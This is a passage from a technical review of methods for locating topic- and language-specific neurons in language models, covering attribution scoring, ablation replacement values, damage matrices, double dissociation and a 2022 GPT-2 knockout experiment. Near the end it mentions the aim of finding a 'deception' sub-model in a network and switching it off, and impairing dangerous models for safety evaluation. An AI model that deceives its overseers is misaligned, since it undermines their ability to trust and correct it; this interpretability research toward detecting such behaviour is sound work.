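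Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which works on minimal pairs: two almost identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the variant) × gradient

where the gradient is that of the difference in score between the two answers. A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, however active it is, so most of what the problems share in grammar, format and vocabulary cancels out. Han and colleagues kept only pairs that the model solved both ways and took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

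This cancellation can also hide neurons that the task needs. A neuron that detects addition would fire equally on both versions and score zero. Minimal variants are also harder to define for some topics. It is easy to change one number in a sum, but much less clear what the minimal variant of a text about law would be. Arora and colleagues handle unpaired text by comparing each activation with zero, which again gives activation times gradient.

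Gradients in deep networks can also be very noisy. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects estimated by attribution patching with the real effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. Replacing the gradient with relevance propagation raised the correlation to 0.956. These figures are for whole blocks and may not carry over to single neurons. Han and colleagues cite a benchmark on which attribution patching came close to the best methods, and they tested their neurons with real knockouts.

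Relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the layers. At each unit, the method divides the relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two neurons contributed 6 and 4 to a total of 10, they get 60% and 40% of the relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. To preserve it through the more complicated parts of a transformer, the method treats some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the number by which the model rescales the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that relevance propagation needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to account for subject-verb agreement. It also took one backward pass instead of ten.

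Le and Li use relevance propagation in CRANE, their method for finding language neurons. They compute a neuron's relevance on many texts in each language and look at how the values are distributed. They want a high kurtosis in the target language and a low one in the others:

kurtosis = average of (relevance − mean)⁴ ÷ (standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron that is highly relevant to every Vietnamese text, with values spread around the mean in a bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. The formula therefore favours the first neuron, though the second may matter more for Vietnamese as a whole. Le and Li use the ranking only to choose candidate neurons, which they then disable to test whether the model depends on them.

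### Discounting neurons that serve every question

A neuron that contributes to chemistry answers may contribute to all other answers too. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, correct for this with a discount they call inverse cluster attribution. They rewrite each question as multiple choice and use integrated gradients to score how much every neuron contributes to the probability of the correct letter. A question's cluster consists of the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score. They then multiply each neuron's score by

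log(number of clusters ÷ (number of clusters containing the neuron + 1))

Search engines use nearly the same formula to give less weight to words that occur in most documents. Chen and colleagues take the 20 highest-scoring neurons and drop any that appear in more than 30% of all clusters. This leaves about 13 neurons per question on average in their subject test and 15 in their language test.

Multiplying a neuron's output weights with the model's vocabulary shows which tokens the neuron promotes. By this measure, one of the dropped neurons promoted the letter B, another the letter C, and others the names of months or words like "and" and "to".

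The discount treats a neuron that serves many subjects the same as one that serves many questions in the same subject. Chen and colleagues' subject test had 552 questions, 100 of them on chemistry. With natural logarithms, a neuron in all 100 chemistry clusters and no others gets a factor of log(552 ÷ 101) = 1.7, and a neuron in just one cluster gets log(552 ÷ 2) = 5.6. The ideal chemistry neuron is therefore discounted more than one tied to a single question. Counting the subjects in which a neuron appears, instead of clusters, would avoid this.

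The formula used to select neurons also affects how much the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons for each subject and found overlaps of 35% to 49% between subjects, compared with 2% to 13% between languages. Armstrong and colleagues' subject groups overlapped by less than 2%. Different models and groupings may explain some of the gap, but the formula also contributes to it. A neuron's domain shares add up to 1, so a high share for one subject leaves less for the others, and few neurons can rank near the top for two. Low overlap between groups is therefore weak evidence that a model handles subjects separately.

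### Grouping neurons without topics

Some methods group neurons without choosing topics in advance. MoEfication divides each feed-forward layer of an ordinary model into blocks like those in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its blocks for each token. It groups neurons with similar input weights, because they respond to similar patterns and so should tend to fire together. The algorithm, balanced k-means, places *k* centre points among the weights and assigns each neuron to a nearby centre, keeping all groups the same size. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats. Pochinkov and colleagues divided each feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B into 128 groups of 112 neurons.

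The groups are of equal size whether or not the model has any such structure, and each is confined to one layer. The grouping also doesn't use the output weights, so two neurons that respond to the same pattern but have opposite effects can end up together. Pochinkov and colleagues found that the neurons they had selected for a topic were more concentrated in a few of these groups than in an untrained model, especially in early and late layers, but the selected neurons didn't fully match the groups.

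*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* groups neurons by the predictions they contribute to. For ten million prompts, the researchers recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest activation-times-gradient scores. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would suggest. For instance, two neurons that each appear in 1% of a million prompts should coincide about 100 times by chance, so 180 joint appearances would be a strong sign of a connection. But 40,000 joint appearances would not be evidence of a connection between neurons that each appear in 20% of those prompts, because about that many would occur by chance. The Leiden algorithm then split the network of links into communities, which are sets of neurons with many links among themselves.

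An AI model labelled 5,281 of the resulting communities that had passed knockout tests. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases and 19.5% as holding back particular words. Only 9.0% had to do with a topic, such as the vocabulary of football or abstract algebra, and these accounted for 3.0% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. The labels may be inaccurate, and the search favours behaviours that occur often. It also covered only the last position of each prompt and, in any one run, put each neuron in a single community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Even so, the result suggests that a model's neurons may not naturally divide by subjects like chemistry and law.

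### What else a "topic neuron" may be tracking

Texts on different topics differ in other ways too, and any of these differences can produce a high score. The most obvious difference is vocabulary. A neuron that detects the word "molecule" will look like a chemistry neuron even if it plays no part in answering chemistry questions.

Han and colleagues considered whether vocabulary could explain the separation between kinds of reasoning, because their physical reasoning tasks mention objects and their social ones mention people. They repeated the selection in GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. The language tasks still separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning no longer separated from one another, so vocabulary alone seems unlikely to explain the separation in the stronger models. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-2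 is far smaller and may also represent the meanings of words less precisely. Similarly, a neuron that seems tied to a language may instead be tied to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses LAPE among its methods, gives this conclusion in its title.

The answer format can also distort which neurons are assigned to a topic. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues fed the model complete multiple-choice questions and found that its activations at the last token grouped by the letter it was about to output rather than by subject, so they switched to the question text alone. Chen and colleagues kept the answer options but shuffled their order and varied the wording of the prompt.

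Writing style is harder to control. Armstrong and colleagues took all their elementary science questions from ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, and their questions on the other three subjects from MMLU, so a neuron that responds to the phrasing of the first two tests would count as an elementary science neuron. In their language comparison, the English came from Wikipedia, the code from programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translations. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia for every language, which removes much of this difference in style.

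Finally, some neurons are extremely active on every topic. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most active 0.1%, about 459 neurons in Mistral-7B, because silencing them harms all topics at once. They also exclude these neurons from the random control, where a few could land by chance and make random damage look far worse than it normally is.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Even a perfect measure of selectivity would not show whether the model needs its selective neurons. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos review several experiments on this question, mostly with image networks. In those networks, a unit is selective if it responds much more to some classes of image than to others. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes worse. Highly selective units were no more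 important than units with no clear preference, and perhaps less so.

Amjad and colleagues confirmed this when they removed units one at a time, but when they removed many together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos attributed the difference to redundancy. Donnelly and Roegiest removed a language model's well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. The review also includes the contrary result on linguistic features mentioned earlier.

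All these experiments silence units in a network that has already been trained, so they can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units to learn its task. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks worked about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and in some cases better. Selectivity may therefore often be a by-product of training that the task does not require.

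Selecting neurons by activation can still be useful. Most of this research concerns single units and classes of images, whereas topic knockouts silence thousands of neurons at once. Armstrong and colleagues chose their language groups by activation alone, and silencing those groups did severe and specific damage, so large differences in activation can evidently identify neurons that the model needs. The differences between academic subjects are much smaller, so a flat damage matrix for those subjects may mean only that activation was a poor guide.

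Leavitt and Morcos propose a more precise test. If more selective units matter more, the damage to a feature should grow with the selectivity of the units removed. If the network relies on patterns across many units, removing the feature's direction should do more damage than removing single units. For a topic group, researchers could silence equal-sized slices of the ranking in order and check whether the damage to the topic falls from one slice to the next.

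## How the neurons are silenced and the damage compared

After choosing a group of chemistry neurons, researchers must decide what to replace the neurons' activations with and how to compare the damage across topics, and either decision can change the conclusion.

### What to put in the neurons' place

Zero is the usual replacement, but it isn't always a neutral value. Take an invented neuron whose activation is 2 on ordinary tokens and 12 on tokens to do with chemistry, which make up a tenth of the text. Its mean activation is 3. Each replacement changes the activation by a different amount:

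| Replacement | Change on an ordinary token | Change on a chemistry token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −12 |
| Mean (3) | +1 | −9 |
| Peak, the most common value (2) | 0 | −10 |
| Value from a random token | usually 0, sometimes +10 | usually −10, sometimes 0 |
| Scaling down by half | −1 | −6 |
| Added noise | random | random |

Setting this neuron to the peak of its activation distribution removes the chemistry signal and changes little else. Setting it to zero also lowers the activation by 2 on every ordinary token, where the neuron carried no information about chemistry. Across thousands of neurons these shifts add up, and later layers receive input unlike any in training. The model then gets worse on texts about law too, so the damage looks general. Using the mean causes a smaller shift, but to a value that this neuron never takes. A value from a random token is realistic, but it sometimes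 signals chemistry in the middle of a text about law. Scaling the activation down keeps part of the signal and still shifts the activation on ordinary tokens. Adding noise doesn't remove the original signal and can push the activation to any value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current text, and it is the only one of the two that reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

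To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the neurons' activations with the constant that does the least damage, measured by how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it draws from, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. If setting the neurons to zero does more damage than the optimal constant, the extra damage must therefore be spoofing.

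They tested this on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task described earlier. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a value from another prompt. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing.

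No formula gives the best constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The result depends on the texts used for fitting. Fitting the constants on chemistry alone would limit spoofing on chemistry but not on law, which would make the knockout look less specific to chemistry than it is.

Another option is to replace each neuron's activation with a counterfactual value, its activation on a closely matched text, such as the same sentence with other names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the input. Li and Janson consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods when a good match exists, but the replacement may contain information about the original text, and a broad topic may have no good match.

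Zero can even strengthen a signal that the researcher wants to remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, a replacement value *v* corresponds to

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) ÷ Δ

where *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. For a true statement, *m* is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, or twice the signal for "false". For a false statement Δ is 2 and λ is +2, which doubles the correct signal. Only *v* = 2 gives a dose of zero. A graded series of doses avoids relying on a single, arbitrary point. In the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, the straight-line response of later components levelled off beyond full inversion.

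### How much the replacement value matters in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared several replacement values for randomly chosen neurons in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They proposed the peak because it should be closest to a neuron's resting value. Replacing half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B lowered next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Values taken from random characters, random tokens or generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%.

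The peak did not always preserve the most accuracy. With 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, accuracy was 6.4% with the peak and 11.2% with zero. The tests used attention neurons, which have no nonlinearity favouring positive values, so the replacement methods may rank differently for feed-forward neurons.

The choice of replacement value seems to affect the size of the damage more than it affects how the damage compares between topics. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with counterfactual, mean and zero replacement. In every domain, all three methods did more damage when applied to that domain's own neurons than to neurons from other domains. The conclusions of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also held with the mean in place of zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling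 five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on mathematical word problems by 40.6% with zero and 36.3% with the mean. General performance fell by 1.0% either way.

The choice between setting neurons to zero and setting them to their average activation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across a range of grammar tests. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. Researchers can therefore check the average activations to see whether the choice is likely to matter.

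Silencing can also be too weak to reveal what neurons do. Antverg and Belinkov studied M-BERT, a multilingual model, and altered the 768 numbers that represent a word between layers rather than feed-forward neurons. For most grammatical features, they could set about 400 of these numbers to zero in layer 2 without changing the output. When they set 600 to 700 to zero, the model got many words wrong, mostly producing nonsensical punctuation instead.

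They then tried what they call translation. To change a word's gender, they shifted each selected number:

new value = old value + α × (average for the other gender − average for the current gender)

The factor α was 8 for the top-ranked number and declined to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Translating 50 numbers in layer 2 for Spanish gender made 49% of the output words wrong, and 37% of all words were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 numbers to zero made 1% of words wrong, and none of these were the right word in the wrong gender.

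The striking contrast doesn't make translation a better knockout. M-BERT could see the words it had to reproduce, which probably limited the damage from zeroing. A step eight times the usual difference between genders also moves the numbers far outside their normal range. Translation shows that the numbers can control gender, but it doesn't test whether the model needs them, as a knockout does.

### Comparing rows, columns and controls

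A random control can account for most of the damage. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the 1% of units most sensitive to grammar with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88%, and replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%. About three quarters of the damage would have occurred anyway. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore measures necessity as

(accuracy with random control − accuracy with chosen group) ÷ intact accuracy

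The paper measures specificity as the damage to a task from silencing its own group, minus the average damage to that task from silencing other tasks' groups. This compares values within a column of the damage matrix, which can mislead when silencing some groups does more harm overall. In the earlier invented example, silencing the law group raised the NLL by 0.60 on law, 0.57 on chemistry and 0.58 on music, while silencing the chemistry and music groups raised it on law by only 0.05 and 0.02. Law's specificity is therefore 0.60 − 0.035 = 0.565, which is large even though silencing the law group damages all three topics almost equally. Comparing within the row instead, by subtracting the law group's average damage to chemistry and music from its damage to law, gives 0.60 − 0.575 = 0.025.

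Rows have the opposite weakness. If one test is more fragile than the rest, every group will seem specific to it. Researchers should therefore check both rows and columns. Averaged over a whole matrix, the row and column gaps are equal, because each uses every off-diagonal cell once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found average gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points for groups of individual neurons, depending on how the neurons were selected. However, silencing the neurons chosen for naming the recipient of an object left accuracy on that task unchanged.

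Many papers report a ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal damage instead. Ratios are easy to grasp, but they become unstable when the off-target damage is close to zero. The invented chemistry group did 0.90 nats of target damage and 0.045 of off-target damage on average, a ratio of 20. With the random control subtracted, these become 0.87 and 0.02. Small errors in the second number then have huge effects:

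| Net off-target damage | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 44 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 174 | 0.87 |
| −0.010 | −87 | 0.88 |

A ratio of 174 here is no better evidence than a ratio of 44. It makes sense to report the difference too, and to test whether it could be due to chance. Han and colleagues randomly reassigned tasks to domains 10,000 times to see how often the random groupings separated as well as the real ones. This test checks whether the domains matter, but it doesn't replace a control that silences randomly chosen neurons.

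### Floors, group sizes and random draws

Accuracy on four-option questions rarely falls far below 25%, the score expected from guessing, however badly the model is damaged, whereas negative log-likelihood (NLL) can keep rising. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on law and 30% on chemistry, and a knockout reduces it to guessing on both. Law loses 55 points and chemistry 5, so the damage looks specific to law. Dividing each loss by the topic's original margin above 25% gives a 100% loss for both.

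Guessing can also make damage look like an improvement. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied models that score answers to help train chatbots. In models trained to prefer harmless answers, they silenced the top 10% of neurons associated with harmlessness. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that such neurons often suppress the opposing goal.

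Knocking out the neurons raised accuracy on one helpfulness test, the easy AlpacaEval pairs, from 17.8% to 35.4%. It lowered accuracy on a set of adversarial pairs from 74.3% to 62.3%. Both scores moved towards 50%, the score for guessing between two answers, as we would expect if the knockout only weakened the models' preferences.

Groups of equal size can share one random control, but they may do very unequal damage to their own topics. Fixing the target damage instead, as described earlier, can make the groups very unequal in size. If law needs 20,000 neurons and chemistry only 500, the law group will do more general harm simply because it is larger. Measuring target damage, off-target damage and a random control at several sizes avoids having to choose between fixing the size and fixing the target damage.

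A single random control can also be unrepresentative. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, knocking out five random attention heads lowered performance on mathematical word problems by 5.99% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82 percentage points, so a single random set of five heads could easily have shown no damage or twice the average.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested neurons tied to 16 elements of the programming language Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for code. For each element, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it and compared the rise in loss with the average for 200 random sets of neurons. In the model as it stood at the end of the main training run, the rise exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 elements. The median difference was 0.40 nats, and the difference for the `try`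 statement was 5.95 nats.

The damage from random sets had a long tail, so Wilam compared the real groups with the random average in nats rather than in standard deviations. With 200 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which a group gets if disabling it does more damage than disabling any of the random sets. Wilam measured the loss only where the element appeared, so these results support the claim that the model needs the neurons for that element, but they can't show that it needs them only for that element.

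### What CRANE's language knockouts show

Le and Li tested CRANE on LLaMA2-7B with multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, each with four options. The intact model scored 45.79%, 34.70% and 37.22%. They compared CRANE's neurons with those chosen by LAPE and with equally many random ones. The table gives the loss in percentage points, with negative values for gains:

| Silenced neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
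|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 10.96 | 6.69 | 9.11 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.13 | 1.56 | 3.78 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.62 | 6.54 | 14.89 | 0.475 |
| Random, for English | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.44 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 2.04 | 3.05 | 1.22 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.93 | 2.01 | 1.22 | 0.060 |
| LAPE, English | 0.03 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.034 |
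| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.26 | 0.90 | −1.11 | 0.000 |

LangSpec-F1 is Le and Li's measure of how specific a knockout is. It combines two quantities:

- **Precision:** target loss ÷ (target loss + largest loss on another language)
- **Recall:** target loss ÷ intact score on the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Gains count as a loss of zero. For CRANE's English neurons, precision is 0.1096 ÷ (0.1096 + 0.0911) = 0.546 and recall is 0.1096 ÷ 0.4579 = 0.239, so LangSpec-F1 is 0.333.

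Silencing the neurons found with LAPE never lowered a score by more than 1.2 points, and the Vietnamese score rose when the Vietnamese neurons were silenced. Silencing also did little harm to the model's written answers, as graded by GPT-4o. The model evidently doesn't depend much on these neurons for such tasks, though they may matter for others.

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons are the strongest evidence that the damage can be specific. Silencing them lowered the Vietnamese score by 13.7 points more than the random control did, compared with 9.7 points for English and 4.5 for Chinese. The Vietnamese score ended at 22.33%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have registered further damage, and the true difference may be larger than measured.

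The evidence that the English neurons are specific to English is much weaker. Silencing them lowered scores by 7.7 points on English and 8.7 on Vietnamese, after subtracting the drop from silencing random neurons. As a share of the margin above guessing, English lost 53%, Chinese 69% and Vietnamese 75%, so the damage was smallest in the target language. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered the English score almost as much as silencing the English neurons did.

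Silencing the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score by 1.56 points, less than the 3.05 points lost from silencing random neurons. Le and Li write that CRANE's LangSpec-F1 beats both baselines across all languages and benchmarks, but their Chinese result contradicts this. Across the whole matrix, after subtracting the losses in the controls, silencing a language's neurons lowered scores by an average of 6.6 points on that language and 4.9 points on the others.

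LangSpec-F1 is part of the problem, because it includes no random control and can be high for general damage. A knockout that reduced scores on all three tests to 25% would be completely unselective, yet its LangSpec-F1 for English would be 0.53, higher than that of any knockout in the table. Precision can also reach its maximum of 1 when the effect is tiny, as it does for LAPE's Chinese neurons, where the loss is 0.6 points.

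Le and Li also silenced the same neurons in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowered performance by 12.0 points on Vietnamese but only 2.9 on English and 2.2 on Chinese, a much clearer difference than in the base model. Silencing the English neurons again did more damage to Vietnamese (7.0 points) than to English (3.1). Le and Li report no control with random neurons for the chat model. Overall, the evidence supports a partly selective Vietnamese group, but not comparable groups for English and Chinese.

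### Double dissociation

The chat result for Vietnamese is a single dissociation, meaning that a knockout harms one ability and largely spares another. The model's Vietnamese may simply be fragile, so that many kinds of damage affect it first. Silencing the English neurons also harmed Vietnamese more, which makes this explanation more plausible.

A second knockout with the opposite pattern would rule it out, as in the experiment on archetypes and topics. Psychologists who study brain damage call such a pair a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which people with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech and people with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Researchers traditionally inferred that the two areas work more or less independently. Many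 also took the dissociation as evidence for modules, separate components that each specialise in one function.

In a damage matrix, a double dissociation is a pair of neuron groups that each damage their own topic more than the other group's topic. CRANE's English and Vietnamese neurons fit this definition in the base model when raw losses are used, but not after the random control is subtracted. On the English test, the English neurons did only 0.3 points more damage than the Vietnamese neurons, while on the Vietnamese test, the Vietnamese neurons did 5.8 points more damage than the English neurons.

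Even a solid double dissociation can occur without modules. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, both neurons contributed to both topics, yet silencing either one removed more of one topic than of the other.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a network that simulated reading by going from a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. A set of "clean-up" units helped turn an imprecise pattern of meaning into the pattern for a known word. Damage to the connections between the spelling and the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words like "justice", while damage to those between the meaning and the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words like "chair", even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this model, and the network relied more on clean-up for them.

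The dissociation arguably revealed a real difference between the two pathways' jobs, but those jobs were not "reading abstract words" and "reading concrete words". *Commentary on Thomas* criticises the inference that two categories defined by an experimenter have separate modules because they dissociate. A chemistry group and a law group might likewise separate because one handles formulas and the other long sentences. Testing chemistry texts without formulas would help to check this.

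Random variation can produce dissociations too. In Plaut's network, random damage to either pathway could impair either kind of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers silenced 200 random groups of neurons, one at a time, some of the lesions would harm chemistry more than law and others would harm law more. One of each, presented together, would look like a double dissociation.

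Researchers are less likely to overstate the difference in damage between topics when they choose the neurons before measuring the damage and use different texts for the two steps. They can still overstate it if they try many selection methods and group sizes and report only the combination that shows the largest difference.

Chater argues that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it, although double dissociations can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules. For example, a well-controlled topic-specific knockout is hard to reconcile with a model in which every topic depends equally on the same neurons.

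## The 2022 GPT-2 experiment that found no topic specificity

In 2022, Nathan Helm-Burger ran an early, informal test of whether damaging a topic's neurons harms that topic most. He weakened groups of neurons in GPT-2 that seemed tied to toxic comments or to athletes. The model got worse on all the topics he tested, and no worse on the targeted topic than on the others. He posted the results on 7 September 2022 in the seventh report of a series on the online forum LessWrong that began with *Progress Report 1* (2022).

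Helm-Burger's long-term aim was to find "sub-models" inside a network, such as one for deception, and to rerun an important decision with them switched off. The rerun would be informative only if switching off a sub-model left the rest of the network working.

### From causal traces to neuron groups

The project began with causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The method compares three runs:

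1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one part of the clean activations.

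The importance of that part is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = probability in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

If the corruption lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.05 and the restoration raised it to 0.20, the indirect effect would be 0.15. Across 1,000 facts, the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward contributions in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

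Helm-Burger changed the code to trace single neurons instead of layers. He began with about 1,200 facts from the original code's demonstration, as he described in *Progress Report 2* (2022). He was not very confident that his version was correct and invited readers to help check it.

He then grouped the neurons in four steps:

1. He linked each neuron to the tokens for which the traces had found it important.
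2. He turned these links into a network of neurons, in which two neurons are connected if they share a token. A token with links to *d* neurons adds 1/(*d* − 1) to the connection between each pair of them. A token that only three neurons share therefore adds 0.5, and one that 101 neurons share adds 0.01.
3. He split the network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, a forerunner of the Leiden algorithm described earlier. It starts with every neuron in its own community and moves neurons between communities as long as this increases the weight of the connections inside them, relative to what chance would produce. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.
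4. He added up the links between each community and each token to see which tokens the community was most strongly tied to.

The second step uses a standard formula from a software library, and the formula takes into account whether a link exists but not how strong it is. A neuron that barely mattered for a token therefore influenced the grouping as much as one that mattered a lot, unless he had removed weak links beforehand.

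The Louvain algorithm can also find communities in a network of random links. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which inspired the project, checks for this by dividing a network into 12 groups, measuring how much connection weight runs between them, and repeating the procedure on 50 copies of the network with shuffled weights. A network counts as unusually clusterable only if it divides more cleanly than its shuffled copies. Helm-Burger considered switching to this paper's clustering method but was put off by having to choose the number of groups in advance.

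It is unclear whether the final test used these communities. They came from traces of facts and had tokens attached to them, not topics like "toxic comments". In *Progress Report 5* (2022), Helm-Burger proposed repeating the traces on text with topic labels, which would have let him label the communities by topic. In the seventh report, he instead describes getting the clusters by altering individual weights with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in a model, which works quite differently from restoring activations. Each community was also confined to a single layer, whereas the final groups included about the same share of every layer. Helm-Burger does not explain how he got from the communities to the final groups.

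### The three tests

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted topic | Toxic comments | Athletes | Toxic comments |
| Share of each layer's neurons | About 2% | 2–3% | About 2% |
| Topics scored | Toxic comments, harmless comments, athletes | Athletes, artists, companies | Same as the first test |
| Prompts per topic | 150 | 800 | 150 |
| Impairment | Noise, scaling | Noise, negative noise, scaling | Noise |
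| Place | Just after the MLP | Just after the MLP | Just before the MLP |

Helm-Burger wanted to impair the neuron groups to varying degrees instead of silencing them completely. In the noise condition, he added random numbers to their activations. These numbers were nominally between −1 and 1, multiplied by an intensity setting, so an intensity of 3 could move an activation by up to 3 in either direction.

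For negative noise, he first subtracted the largest random number from all of them, so that none was above zero. At the same intensity, the changes would then run from −6 to 0, which lowers the group's activations by about 3 on average as well as scrambling them. In the scaling condition, he multiplied the activations by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 would be an ordinary knockout.

He scored the model on keywords. For the Wikipedia topics, he chose words specific to the topic, prompted the model with the one to three sentences before each word, and measured its loss and accuracy on that word. Scoring only these words was a good choice, because ordinary English words dilute a topic's effect on the loss when it is measured over running text.

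Helm-Burger predicted that stronger impairment would make the model steadily worse, and the smooth curves in his results confirmed this. He also predicted that performance would fall most on the targeted topic, but he found no sign of this in any of the tests and called the hypothesis disproven.

He saw two practical uses for the first result, neither of which requires the damage to be specific to one topic. Outside evaluators could test a potentially dangerous model in a heavily impaired state, then reduce the impairment step by step until the model reached a safety limit. They could also compare two models with perfect scores by measuring how much impairment each tolerates.

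### Why the second hypothesis remains open

Helm-Burger does not report disabling random neurons as a control, so it is unclear whether the selected neurons mattered for all the topics or were no more important than random ones.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already described a suitable control. It silences groups of neurons in a network that sorts inputs into classes, then silences random groups for comparison. It compares the overall loss of accuracy and the range of losses across classes. If silencing a group lowers accuracy by 30 points on one class and 5 on another, the range is 25 points. A group that is specialized for particular classes should produce a wider range than random groups do.

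The experiment may also not have impaired neurons in the usual sense. Helm-Burger writes that he adjusted "the hidden activation" just after the MLP layer, before the model added the result to the residual stream. "Hidden activation" could mean the neurons, but the position he describes is that of the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, each MLP layer has 6,400 neurons and outputs 1,600 numbers, each a weighted sum over all the neurons. So 2% could mean 128 neurons or 32 output numbers.

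Altering an output number would spread damage across topics even if every neuron served a single topic. Suppose a neuron for athletes has output weights 0.2 and −0.4, and a neuron for artists has 0.3 and 0.1. Silencing the athlete neuron leaves the artist neuron's contribution intact, but altering the first output number disturbs the contributions of both.

The third test makes the second reading more likely. The residual stream just before the MLP also has 1,600 numbers, so a group of output numbers could be reused there unchanged, while a group drawn from 6,400 neurons could not.

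Adding noise also tends to spread damage across topics. Even a neuron with zero activation on every subject except athletes would receive the same noise on a text about a company as on one about a footballer. Scaling avoids this problem because it leaves an activation of zero unchanged. The scaling results are therefore the better evidence against specificity, provided that he scaled neurons and not output numbers.

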